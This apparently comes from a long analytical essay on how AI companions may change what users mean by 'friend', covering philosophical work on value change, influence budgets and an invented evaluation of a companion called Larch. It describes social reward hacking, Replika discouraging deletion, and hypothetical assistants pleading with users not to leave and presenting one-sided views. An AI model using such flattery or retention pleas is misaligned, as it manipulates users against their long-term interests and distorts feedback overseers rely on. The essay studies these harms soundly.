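The developer could keep the old membership, so that the wish covers only those Ruth would have counted as friends last year. The advertisements then don't conflict with it, though they may conflict with other wishes, such as one for privacy. This translation is fairly easy to apply if Ruth sorted some cases before she started using the assistant. It also requires the developer to count the loss of her colleague. But it leaves her without protection where she may need it most, because she now tells the assistant things she used to tell only friends.

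The developer could instead keep the old purpose. If Ruth wanted loyal friends so that she could safely confide in someone, her wish now applies to the assistant too, and the advertisements would violate it. Jeroen Hopster and Guido Löhr similarly argue that when a technology disrupts people's concepts, the main task is often to adapt those concepts so that they keep serving their function, rather than to improve them. On their account, the concept of brain death preserved the distinction between life and death in this way.

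But a concept can have several functions. Ruth may also have valued loyalty because people give something up to be loyal, which shows that she matters to them. An assistant that gives up nothing to be with her can't serve that purpose, no matter how well it keeps her secrets.

Companies also have an interest in which function people choose to keep. Hopster and Löhr discuss whether humans and robots could love each other. If love depends only on how someone speaks and behaves, a sufficiently lifelike robot could love, but if it requires certain emotions and intentions, present robots can't. Hopster and Löhr expect the robot industry to benefit from the first view, since it could then present its products as capable of real love. A developer who could define the function of "friend" would have a similar incentive.

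The third translation is to ask what the earlier Ruth would say if she knew that she would one day confide in an assistant every evening. She might say that it must keep her secrets, or that it should discourage her from sharing them. This lets her interpret her own wish, and a developer could approximate her answer by asking similar people in a holdout group.

But if Paul is right, no description could fully inform her. She might have to use the assistant for a month to understand what it is like, and by then she might already have begun to think like the later Ruth. Her answer could also depend on whether the developer described the assistant as a companion or a program, which is Sugden's problem again.

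An evaluator can use different translations for different questions. The old membership is best for identifying which relationships Ruth has lost, while the old purpose is better for deciding how the assistant should treat her. Asking informed non-users is most useful when her old wishes had several purposes that now conflict.

### People with no earlier values

Ruth's niece Ella, also invented, has talked with an assistant since she was three and learned partly from it what a friend is. A developer can't consult an idea of friendship that she held before the assistant influenced her, because she never had one.

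Ella will probably approve of whichever idea of friendship she grows up with, just as Mary, who had no view about health insurance, was happy with whichever plan she got. Ella's later approval therefore can't show that the idea was a good one. The developer could instead judge the assistant by her parents' idea of friendship, which is more independent of the assistant. But that idea isn't Ella's, and a rule that held each generation to its parents' concepts would also have prevented the change in what counts as rape.

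Pettigrew discusses adults who have not yet settled what they want. A government might nudge them toward goals they would have chosen if they had thought about it, or toward ones they would not have chosen. Some liberals think people are autonomous as long as they endorse their goals when they reflect on them and on how they acquired them. Pettigrew points out that this view does not rule out nudging people toward goals they would not have chosen, because they may endorse those goals afterwards.

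Pettigrew rejects the second kind for a different reason: it lets a government shape what its citizens want, much as party propaganda in schools would. The objection may apply to any actor with great power over people's lives. A company whose assistant talks with millions of children every day could be such an actor.

Pettigrew would allow the first kind of nudge if there were strong evidence of what people would choose. This evidence would mostly be statistical and come from similar people who have already considered the question. A government could collect this evidence for pensions. For Ella, the developer would need to study similar children who learned about friendship without assistants, and such children may become hard to find. What a three-year-old "would choose" is also unclear, since that depends on who brings her up.

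All children get their first concepts from other people, so an assistant's influence on those concepts isn't objectionable in itself. But parents, teachers and storybooks often disagree, whereas one assistant could teach the same idea to a whole generation. An evaluator can still follow Sunstein's suggestion and study children's welfare directly, for example by checking whether Ella can make up with someone after a quarrel or notice when a classmate needs comfort. Deciding that these abilities matter is also a value judgment, but people with quite different ideas of friendship could agree on it.

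### When a whole society changes

Friendship is a shared concept, so people can't easily keep using an old version of it when others have changed theirs. Suppose most people begin to count assistants as friends. Ruth's sister, who has never used an assistant, may keep her old criteria. But if she says that a neighbor has no friends, others will think of the neighbor's assistant and tell her she is wrong.

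Since even a holdout group will then have changed, a developer who wants to use earlier values has to rely on old surveys. Some of the people who answered them will have died, so the developer is partly following the wishes of the dead. As Parfit notes, some philosophers accept that acting against a dead person's unconditional desires can be against that person's interests. But it would be strange to give those desires more authority over an assistant than the desires of the people who use it.

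Judging by later values has a different problem. If the developer simply follows the majority, it will adopt the new concept, however people came to hold it, and overrule those who still hold the old one, even if they bear much of the burden. Ruth's sister might get fewer visits and have no say in how the assistant treats Ruth.

Parfit argues that if it doesn't matter when someone holds a value, it is hard to explain why it should matter who holds it. A developer who gives weight to Ruth's earlier values therefore has little reason to ignore her sister, who still holds them and can defend them. While such people remain, an evaluator can ask them to sort cases and explain their reasons, which is better than reconstructing what Ruth used to think.

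A society can also change one concept while another takes over its function. Hopster and Löhr think of concepts as a network in which a change to one puts pressure on the others. If "friend" no longer implied that people can need each other, people might start using another word for relationships in which they do. An evaluator who compared only the old and new meanings of "friend" would then report a loss, even though people still recognized and valued the same relationships. If no such word appeared, people would have lost a way to talk about being needed, and a survey of how many friends they had would not reveal that loss.

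## Judging the way a change came about

An evaluator could look at how Ruth got from her old idea of friendship to her new one, instead of choosing between them. If she thought about the new idea, tried it out and could have gone back to the old one, the evaluator would accept her 9. If the assistant wore down her old idea without her noticing, the evaluator would discount the 9, even if the new idea was a good one.

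### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that people's values are malleable, and in the next essay in the series that some ways of changing them are legitimate and others are not. Legitimacy is a term from political philosophy, where it concerns how an institution gets and uses its power. A legitimate change of values can still be a change for the worse, just as a legitimate government can pass a bad law.

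Two invented jazz lovers illustrate the idea. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He listens closely for several weeks, goes to more concerts, and comes to love jazz. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so anyone who objects only to Elsa's case must be objecting to how she acquired it.

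Ammann suggests two criteria: how far the person determined the change themselves, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it along the way. Daniel's suspicion matters for the first criterion. It is what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, one that comes from a partial grasp of a value the person can't yet fully appreciate. This helps with Paul's puzzle about becoming a vampire. Daniel can't choose jazz for the sake of a love he doesn't have, but he can have a good reason to find out what his friend hears in it.

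Many cases fall in between. Finley starts to love jazz after a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it. Finley had no prior interest in jazz, and the company wanted viewing time, but nobody coerced Finley. Ammann treats the change as partly legitimate.

One reader objected that people may reasonably agree to a change they can't interrupt, as when someone crosses a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous. Ammann conceded that the criteria would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. Ammann accepts this loss because abandoning legitimacy could lead to much worse outcomes. This reasoning seems right for a company's assistant, since a developer who may skip the process whenever the result is good also gets to decide which results are good.

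An influence can also fail a process test no matter which side of the question is right. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues built argued for leniency with some people and strictness with others, depending on their first rating. It chose its arguments by which way they would move each person.

### Preventing a change

Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should also not block legitimate changes. One way to block them is to pin a value down too early. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes "value collapse", in which people replace a rich value with an explicit measure and stop noticing what the measure leaves out. A student who aims at a high grade average may lose interest in anything that grades don't reward. If Ruth's assistant stored her idea of a friend as a short list and introduced her only to people who fit it, she would have fewer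 chances to like somebody who didn't.

In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant can hold people back even if it keeps updating its estimate of their values. At each step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way toward the user's present values. If those values change at a steady speed, the estimate settles 1/λ steps behind. With λ at 0.1, the assistant pulls the user toward the values they held ten steps ago. A higher λ shortens the delay, but it also makes the assistant adapt faster to changes that it caused illegitimately.

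### Two routes to the same idea of a friend

Suppose Ruth begins to suspect that she keeps people close by being useful to them. She asks her assistant whether friends have to need each other. It gives her the best arguments on both sides and mentions that its developer may profit if she decides they don't have to. She discusses it with her sister, who disagrees. She spends some afternoons with a neighbor who never asks for anything, and she enjoys the visits. After several months she drops her requirement that friends need each other, and she can explain why.

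In another version, she never considers the question. Over a year of evening conversations, the assistant keeps describing itself as a friend who is always there for her, because earlier users rated such replies highly. It agrees when she complains about her sister. When she talks about deleting the app, it tells her how much it would miss her. She sees her sister less, and eventually she finds herself calling the assistant a friend.

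Ruth's new criteria and her 9 could be the same in both versions. By Ammann's standards, the first change is legitimate but the second mostly isn't. Ruth did not direct the second change, and the assistant made it harder for her to stop. The second change is still closer to Finley's case than to Elsa's.

Parts of the second version have already happened. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) report that Replika chatbots have discouraged users from deleting the app. They also quote a blogger who, after hours of conversation, fell in love with an AI character without expecting or wanting to.

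Researchers have tried to draw this distinction in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives coding rules for "value judgment distortion" by an AI. The rules exclude "genuine moral learning", in which a user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels the result represents their own values. They also exclude cases where the AI helps a user articulate values they already held, or where a user regrets an action but not the values behind it.

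A coder following the rules would clear the first Ruth but could miss the second, because the coder must be able to attribute the distortion to the AI's influence within a single conversation. If her idea of a friend changed slightly in each of 300 conversations, any one of them might not contain enough evidence. Her feeling that the new idea is her own would not help the coder much either, since an influence she never noticed could produce the same feeling.

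### Aligning a relationship

Kirk and Gabriel's paper proposes "socioaffective alignment", aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other. Developers usually treat a person's goals and feedback as independent of the system, but in a close relationship, the system can change what the person wants and how they perceive what they are getting.

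The main danger Kirk and colleagues describe is "social reward hacking". Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the system's designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean. In social reward hacking, an AI uses relational cues such as flattery to get longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without the developer or the user intending it, which makes it hard to detect.

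Kirk and colleagues judge such relationships by three psychological needs: competence, autonomy, and relatedness (a sense of belonging). Each need comes with a dilemma. An assistant that does everything for its users may satisfy them now but leave them less capable later. Its advice can help them choose but also make the choice less their own. Its company may ease loneliness but make ordinary conflict with people harder to bear. Kirk and colleagues admit that legitimate preference change is difficult to distinguish from undue influence in practice.

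They recommend tools that would help users recognize patterns they would not endorse if they knew about them. An evaluator could turn this into a test by showing Ruth how often the assistant called itself her friend and why training favored those replies, then seeing whether she keeps her new criteria. If she drops them, the change probably depended on concealment. If she keeps them, the result is less clear, because knowing about an influence may not remove it. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary watched for months as he wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a therapist. She knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

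The three needs also assume a view of what is good for people, so this is not purely a test of process, though an evaluator may welcome that. If relatedness is an experience of belonging, a warm assistant might provide it, and the evaluator would still have to decide whether that is the kind of belonging people need.

### Telling change from noise

An evaluator has to establish that someone's standard changed before judging how it changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how much people's moral choices vary over days, with no assistant trying to influence them. In each of up to five sessions, participants made 60 choices about which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every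 session, shuffled so that participants would not recognize them.

The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. In the sorting tests described earlier, someone who departs from their usual answer at random 20 percent of the time will give different answers on two occasions 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent of the time. If Ruth sorted ten borderline friends that way, she would sort about three of them differently a year later, even if her idea of friendship had stayed the same.

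Unstable answers also made people harder to model. The researchers compared 147 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both relatively stable with 153 for whom both were unstable. They trained a separate model on each person's choices, using a method similar to a common way of aligning language models, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was only 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model made more errors than the individual models did for every group. Models of the unstable people also got worse over later sessions in three of four tests.

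Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow a change in someone's answers when it comes from reflection or new values, and ignore it when it comes from tiredness or wandering attention. Carelessness can't easily explain all the changes, since people changed their answers more often on comparisons they found hard, and somewhat more often when they took longer to decide. To tell the two kinds of change apart, the researchers recommend collecting people's explanations as well as their choices.

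### A budget for influence

A developer who can't find out why people changed could still limit how much an assistant changes them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose a rule called bounded influence. Let θₜ stand for a person's preferences at time t, π for the way the assistant behaves, and π₀ for a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The divergence at time t is

Δ(t) = d(expected θₜ under π, expected θₜ under π₀)

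where d is some measure of distance. The assistant must satisfy two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

B is the total budget from time 0 to T, and δ_max is the limit per step. For example, suppose θ is the weight, out of 100, that Ruth gives to being needed by her friends, B is 20, and δ_max is 8 per month.

| Month | Baseline weight | Weight with the assistant | Divergence | Total so far |
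|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 39 | 35 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 38 | 32 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 37 | 30 | 7 | 19 |
| 5 | 36 | 29 | 7 | 26 |

The assistant never exceeds the monthly limit, but it goes over budget in the fifth month even though it does not widen the gap that month. The total grows because a change keeps using up the budget for as long as it lasts, so even a small permanent change will exceed any fixed budget if the period is long enough.

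Kanwal and Tran intend the per-step limit to control the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline. An assistant that moved Ruth eight points overnight would stay within the limit, while one that moved her a point a month would exceed it in the ninth month. To control speed, a developer would have to limit how much that distance grows from one month to the next.

Using expected values causes another problem. If the assistant is equally likely to raise Ruth's weight by ten points or lower it by ten, the expected weight equals the baseline and the divergence is zero. The rule can also miss a new criterion if θ does not include it. Kanwal and Tran suggest that when preferences are hard to observe, developers could compare what people would do in a fixed situation. For categories, a similar test would have users and a holdout group sort the same cases.

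Bounded influence measures only the amount of change, so an honest argument uses as much of the budget as flattery that moves Ruth equally far. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with four other requirements. One is that the assistant should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences. Another is that people should endorse the whole course of events afterwards, but this test relies on their final preferences, and a persuasive assistant could produce the endorsement.

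Somebody also has to set the budget. Kanwal and Tran leave B, δ_max, the distance measure and the baseline open, and say that choosing them involves value judgments. A developer that earns more from attached users has a reason to choose a generous budget. If Ruth sets it, she should probably do so before she starts, and any later increase could take effect only after some time away from the assistant. A regulator would be more independent, but a single limit would suit people badly. Someone trying to stop gambling, for example, wants to change a great deal, and Kanwal and Tran note that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing path includes addiction. Allowing larger changes when the user asks for them would be reasonable, but it would bring back the question of self-determination that the budget seemed to avoid.

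### Rules for a good assistant

Another approach is to set standards for the assistant's conduct. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are a poor alignment target when people's values themselves change. If someone has only learned new facts, an assistant can serve their better-informed preferences. But if their values drift, or they deliberately take up a new way of life, their later preferences may be no better informed than their earlier ones.

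They propose aligning an assistant with the norms of its role. In their view, developers already do something like this, since raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows what a person values or pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating or restricting them, and it respects other people's values too.

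This is practical because a developer doesn't have to choose between Ruth's 2 and her 9 before asking whether a good assistant would tell her how much it would miss her. It also gives some weight to her sister. But the norms still require distinguishing acceptable change from manipulation, for which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Ammann. Assistants could also change the category "good assistant". After years with warm assistants, people might think that a good one should be a companion, and the raters' idea of "helpful" would shift too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to decide the norms collectively. Assistants would have less influence on an earlier decision, but it could not account for everything people later learn about them.

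### What people would want after an ideal process

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, goes further and imagines an ideal process that nobody has gone through. In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. The proposal extends this from one missing fact to everything humanity would want if people knew more, thought more and had "grown up farther together".

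Yudkowsky adds that people's wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so that only the desires they want included will count. Ruth could ask to leave out any desire that her assistant had created to keep her talking. Extrapolation also involves self-knowledge. Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, and he would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded. An evaluator who only asks people for their reasons would miss Fred's real motive.

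The proposal was meant for a superintelligence. Arbital's later article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as too difficult for a first advanced AI, partly because phrases such as "know more" are value-laden. The article's treatment of moral change is still useful. If the ancient Greeks had built a powerful AI around their values, they might have told it to aim for glorious deaths in battle. Telling it to follow future opinion instead would not have worked, because the AI would influence that opinion. Arbital suggests accepting changes in values that people would make if they learned facts, considered more arguments or understood themselves better.

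These changes may not lead to one answer. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable an extrapolation is, "muddle" for how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. If Ruth would reach different ideas of friendship depending on which argument she heard first, her volition has a large spread. Yudkowsky also thinks that a human helping another human should not go beyond what the other would readily agree to.

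When an extrapolation is uncertain, Yudkowsky would give more weight to warnings than to positive instructions. A developer could follow this rule by avoiding changes that nearly every well-informed version of Ruth would regret, without steering her toward the idea of friendship that some of them prefer. If well-informed people still disagreed about whether friends must need each other, the assistant would leave the question to Ruth.

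But Ruth's imagined growth is supposed to happen alongside others. If those others include assistants, they would influence her again, in a process meant to correct for their influence. Yudkowsky allows the process to leave out some social influences, such as the most appealing trash television. Someone would have to decide whether to exclude a warm assistant, like the television, or include it, like her friends.

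### When the idea of manipulation changes too

Every version of the process test uses contested concepts, such as autonomy and manipulation, and assistants might change those as well. A year ago, Ruth might have called it manipulation when someone says "I'd miss you" to keep a customer, but now she may call it kindness. If she judges the process by her present concept, she will approve of it. Teng and colleagues warn that persuasive systems designed for profit could make manipulative persuasion seem normal, and people may stop calling something manipulation once they consider it normal.

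An evaluator can reduce this problem by recording plainer facts, such as whether Ruth heard the case against her new view, whether the assistant disclosed who would benefit, whether its replies changed when she talked about leaving, and whether she could stop using it without losing something she relied on. People who disagree about what manipulation is could still agree on these facts. The evaluator could also write the test before deployment and give the records to several judges, including some who have never used an assistant.

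These measures do not fully answer the objection. The choice of facts to record depends on someone's idea of manipulation, and that person has to choose between an earlier idea and a later one, so the original dilemma returns in a narrower form. People who disagree about friendship, and even about autonomy, can agree that Elsa's cult treated her wrongly. They are less likely to agree about Finley, and most users of assistants are probably more like Finley.

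### Changes that nobody reasons about

Cultural change poses a different difficulty, since much of it does not come from anyone's reasoning. *Constructive Alignment* cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that conditions early in life shape people's core values and that a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 80 percent of people think friends must be able to need each other. If young people, of whom only 30 percent think so, replace a fifth of the population, the share falls to 70 percent.

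In Ammann's account, a change can be legitimate even if people did not reason their way to it. Requiring such reasoning would rule out much of moral history, including many changes that we now consider progress. The account also allows for degrees of legitimacy and gray areas. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explicitly allow a good assistant's user to change through drift. On this reading, pressure and concealment count against a change, but the absence of an argument does not.

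For a whole society, the ability to change course may be a better criterion than individual reasoning. People can revise a shared idea of friendship more easily if they got it from many independent sources, if some of their neighbors still hold a different idea, and if they can see who is promoting it. Slow change through families, books and quarrels often meets these conditions. The same change through one company's assistant might not meet them, even if it took just as long.

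This criterion also applies to Ruth's niece Ella. Like any child, she could not have reasoned her way to her first idea of friendship. But an evaluator can still check whether she regularly meets people who understand friendship differently, and whether her assistant helps her take their views seriously or explains them away.

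## A worked evaluation of a deployed assistant

Larch is an invented assistant that people use for recipes, emails and homework. Its developer wants to add a companion that remembers users' lives, asks about them and says it is fond of them. An outside team has to find out whether the companion serves its users and recommend whether to keep it. All the figures for Larch are invented too.

### Before launch

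The team recruits 4,000 Larch users who want to try the companion and gives it to a random half of them. The other half, the holdout group, keeps the ordinary Larch and gets the companion after the study. If the holdout group had been people who turned the companion down, the two groups might have started with different ideas of friendship.

Because the holdout group still uses Larch, the study can measure only what the companion adds, not the effect of AI as a whole. Many studies have this limitation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that even the strongest research on whether companions replace human company, a four-week trial and a 12-month panel, had no comparison group without AI.

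Everyone rates from 0 to 100 how far Larch is "a good friend to me". They also rate vignettes about invented friends on the same scale and mark which items on a list are essential to friendship. One item is mutual care, meaning each friend looks after the other. The team includes it because a companion can seem to care for its user but doesn't need care in return. This criterion may also be at risk. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults, suggests that companions may make the compromise and mutual care of human relationships feel less worthwhile.

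The team also asks how many people each participant has helped or received help from in the past month, because a count depends less on a person's standards than a rating does. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that people who talked with a sycophantic AI for three weeks became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Those interactions may have become worse, or the participants may have begun to expect more of people.

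Finally, before seeing any results, the team writes down how it will judge the process of any change and what it will do if its standards conflict. Otherwise it could pick whichever standard gives the answer the developer wants.

### Six months later

| Measure | Companion users | Holdout group |
|---|---|---|
| "Good friend to me" | 40 → 60 | 40 → 45 |
| Average change in vignette ratings | +12 | +3 |
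| Call mutual care essential to friendship | 70% → 50% | 70% → 66% |

The developer could truthfully announce that users' ratings rose by 20 points. But the holdout group's ratings rose by 5 without the companion, which leaves 15. Users also rated the unchanged vignettes 12 points higher, so much of their increase probably comes from using the scale more generously. Subtracting each group's vignette change from its rating change gives

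(20 − 12) − (5 − 3) = 6

The corrected effect is 6 points. If individual corrected changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error with 2,000 people in each group is about 1.5 points. With 100 in each group, it would be about 7 points, so the team could not rule out that the companion had no effect.

However, users' criteria for friendship also changed. The share who call mutual care essential fell by 20 points, compared with 4 in the holdout group, a net fall of 16 points. Vignettes can't correct for this change in criteria, so the team can't read the 6 points as an improvement on a single scale of friendship.

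The whole corrected gain might come from users who changed their criteria. Suppose a fifth of users dropped mutual care and their corrected ratings rose by 40 points, while nobody else's changed. The average would rise by 0.2 × 40 = 8 points, which is the full corrected gain. The team should therefore look separately at users who kept the criterion. That comparison is still imperfect, because people who keep a criterion under pressure may differ in other ways from people who drop it.

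### Taking the companion away

To test whether the new criteria last without the companion, the team next withdraws it from 500 randomly selected users for eight weeks.

Taking the companion away could hurt people. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when an AI companion got a personality update. The Larch team therefore asks for consent before the study begins, warns people before removing the companion, and gives it back to anyone who asks. The team keeps surveying those people as part of the withdrawal group, since leaving them out would remove the most attached users from the results.

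Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested a withdrawal of this kind by randomly assigning 625 US ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and about 84 percent of them used it mostly for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. They could have missed someone who used a different assistant on a phone and didn't admit it.

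Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. They also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact, but no significant change in mood, general well-being or time spent working. In their written answers, about 8 percent described asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on how much they used it each day.

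Two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations. Its members also said they were using AI less, although the usage records that some participants shared did not show a significant difference. The benefit may have lasted after the break ended, or it may have persisted because the group was still using AI less.

Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. The final survey was completed by 86 percent of those assigned to fourteen days without AI and 74 percent of those assigned to one day. Adjusting for this difference gave similar estimates. Among those who finished, 81 percent of the fourteen-day group and 92 percent of the one-day group fully complied. If some people secretly kept using AI, the effect of stopping would look smaller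 than it is.

Zhao and colleagues did not ask what participants require of a friend or whether they had begun to use the loneliness scale differently. The experiment is therefore good evidence that giving up an assistant can change people's social lives, but it can't show whether their idea of friendship changed. Researchers could test this by adding the vignettes and criteria to the same design. They could also collect people's reasons, as *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) did through diaries and interviews with 10 people in South Korea who tried to do without language models.

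In Larch's case, suppose the share calling mutual care essential rises from 50 to 60 percent among those who lose the companion and stays at 50 percent among those who keep it. That would reverse half of the original fall. If Elster is right that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when people's options change, some users had probably adjusted their idea of friendship to the companionship they had. But they may also have learned something from the withdrawal, since losing a companion through a business's decision gives someone a new reason to think that friends should be committed to each other.

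Withdrawal can't replace the holdout group, because an effect may remain after its cause is removed, as the experiment with X's feeds suggested. But Zhao and colleagues point out that people who don't use AI are becoming scarce, which will make experiments on new users harder to run. Larch's team can still use both withdrawal and a holdout group.

### Three verdicts on the same companion

The companion does badly when judged by the values users held before launch. Most of them said then that friendship requires mutual care, which the companion can't take part in. They might still have welcomed it as a pleasant extra if it hadn't affected their friendships. But if the number of people they exchange help with has fallen from six to five, while the holdout group's has stayed at six, they have lost something they considered essential, and the companion doesn't replace it.

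By users' later values, the companion is a success. They give it a 60, and in this example most of them want to keep it and don't mind exchanging help with fewer people. They can also describe what it is like to live with this companion, which nobody could have done before launch.

To judge the process, suppose the team reads conversations that users agreed to share. When users complained about a friend, the companion often replied that real friends are simply there for you, and it seldom mentioned any other view. When users talked about leaving, it told them how much it would miss them. Few of the users who dropped mutual care from their idea of friendship remember thinking about the question. On this evidence, the process was bad. The survey alone couldn't have shown this, because a companion that presented several views and made it easy to leave could have produced the same results.

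### A rule for when the standards disagree

Before launch, the team could agree to follow users' earlier and later values when both support the same decision. If they conflict, the team would follow the later values only if the change passes the process test. If the change fails the test, or the evidence is unclear, the team would follow the earlier values and choose a remedy that the developer can easily reverse.

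For Larch, users' earlier and later values conflict and the process that changed them was bad, so users' later approval does not count in the companion's favor. The team recommends against releasing this version to everyone. The developer should remove the replies that define friendship and the pleas to stay, then test the new version on people who have never had the companion. Current users may keep the revised companion if they want it, after the developer has told them what the study found. Taking it away from all of them would cause distress and might not restore their old friendships.

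The main argument for the rule is that it prevents a developer from benefiting when it changes users' standards by pressure or concealment. The developer can still benefit from a change that users make with good information and a real chance to reconsider, so the rule doesn't hold people to their old values forever. The rule also gives the developer a reason to collect evidence about how users' standards changed, since missing evidence counts against the product.

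The team also has a practical reason to favor users' earlier values when the evidence is unclear. Wrongly delaying a good companion deprives users of it for some months, but if the team wrongly approves a bad one, the developer may train the next version on the changed users' ratings, and soon there may be no unaffected group left to reveal the mistake.

But the evidence about a process will often be unclear, so the rule may favor earlier values most of the time. That is unfair to users whose earlier values were worse. Someone who used to exhaust herself caring for demanding friends may be right to drop mutual care, even if she can't explain how she came to do so. The rule would discount her judgment because of how other people changed. The developer could reduce this problem by letting each user choose whether to use the companion, but some would choose it because of its influence on them.

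The process test also depends on someone's idea of undue pressure, which assistants may have affected. Even if users' earlier and later values agree, both can be wrong or leave out other people. Users who had never cared about their sisters might approve of the companion under both sets of values while their sisters saw less of them. The team therefore needs a separate check for harm to people who don't use the product. The rule also can't be applied to young children, who have no earlier values to consult.

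### Errors that could change the verdict

A contaminated holdout group usually makes the effect look too small. Suppose that a quarter of Larch's holdout group used a similar companion from another company and that it changed them just as much. The measured difference would be three quarters of the true effect, so a net fall of 16 points in the share calling mutual care essential would mean a true effect of about 21 points. Public talk about AI friends may also have caused some of the holdout group's 4-point fall, and subtracting that fall leaves this influence out of the estimate.

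When dissatisfied users leave, the product usually looks too good. Suppose a fifth of the companion users quit and did not answer the second survey, but their views had not changed. If the remaining users gave the results in the table, the true average rating would be 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56, not 60. The true share calling mutual care essential would be 54 percent, not 50, so the team would also have overestimated the change in criteria. The error can go the other way in a withdrawal study, where those who miss the companion most may be the ones who drop out.

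The remedy is to survey everyone assigned to a group, including those who have stopped using the product. This is hard over long periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them about a year later. Kirk and colleagues kept 91 percent of those who began their month-long trial, and no group lost more people than the others. They paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for completing each week.

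Short trials tend to overestimate how much people will like a companion, as the fading appeal of the warm AI in that trial suggests. They also tend to underestimate slower changes. If what people mean by "friend" changes slowly, a one-week test of Larch could show high ratings and no change in meaning, and both results would make the companion look better than it is.

Leading questions push answers toward whatever they suggest. "How good a friend has Larch been to you?" assumes that Larch is a friend, so it would probably raise ratings. Some of the increase would cancel out if both groups got the same question, but companion users might accept the assumption more readily. "Should friends be there whenever you need them?" could encourage people to put availability ahead of mutual care, and the team would then overestimate how far users' criteria had changed.

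Even a carefully worded scale can restrict answers. The tool-to-friend scale that Kirk and colleagues used left no clear place for someone who thought their AI was neither. A study's apparent purpose can also influence answers. People who give up AI for two weeks may guess that researchers expect them to feel less lonely. Zhao and colleagues had their comparison group give up AI for a day partly to reduce this effect, but participants still knew how long their own break was.

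### What developers measure now

Developers have published several kinds of tests for unhealthy attachment, most of which examine what the assistant writes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced one called "Emotional Reliance" in October 2025, in which AI models check whether ChatGPT's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that the updated model scored 97 percent, up from 50 percent.

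OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also did better than its predecessor on an emotional-reliance test for users under 18. OpenAI's policy is that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. Tests like these might detect the Larch companion's pleas to stay, but they score only the model's replies, so they can't show what users come to mean by "friend".

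For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used AI models to rate 1.5 million real Claude conversations from December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, and even fewer had severe potential to distort value judgments. The researchers detected no case in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted, but they warn that transcripts usually don't show people's values. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that relied on these ratings could therefore reward the influence it was trying to prevent.

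Some developers also ask users about their lives. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied how emotional use of ChatGPT relates to well-being (MIT Media Lab, *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*). Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March, and 624 of them again in September, about their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026). Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used Claude.

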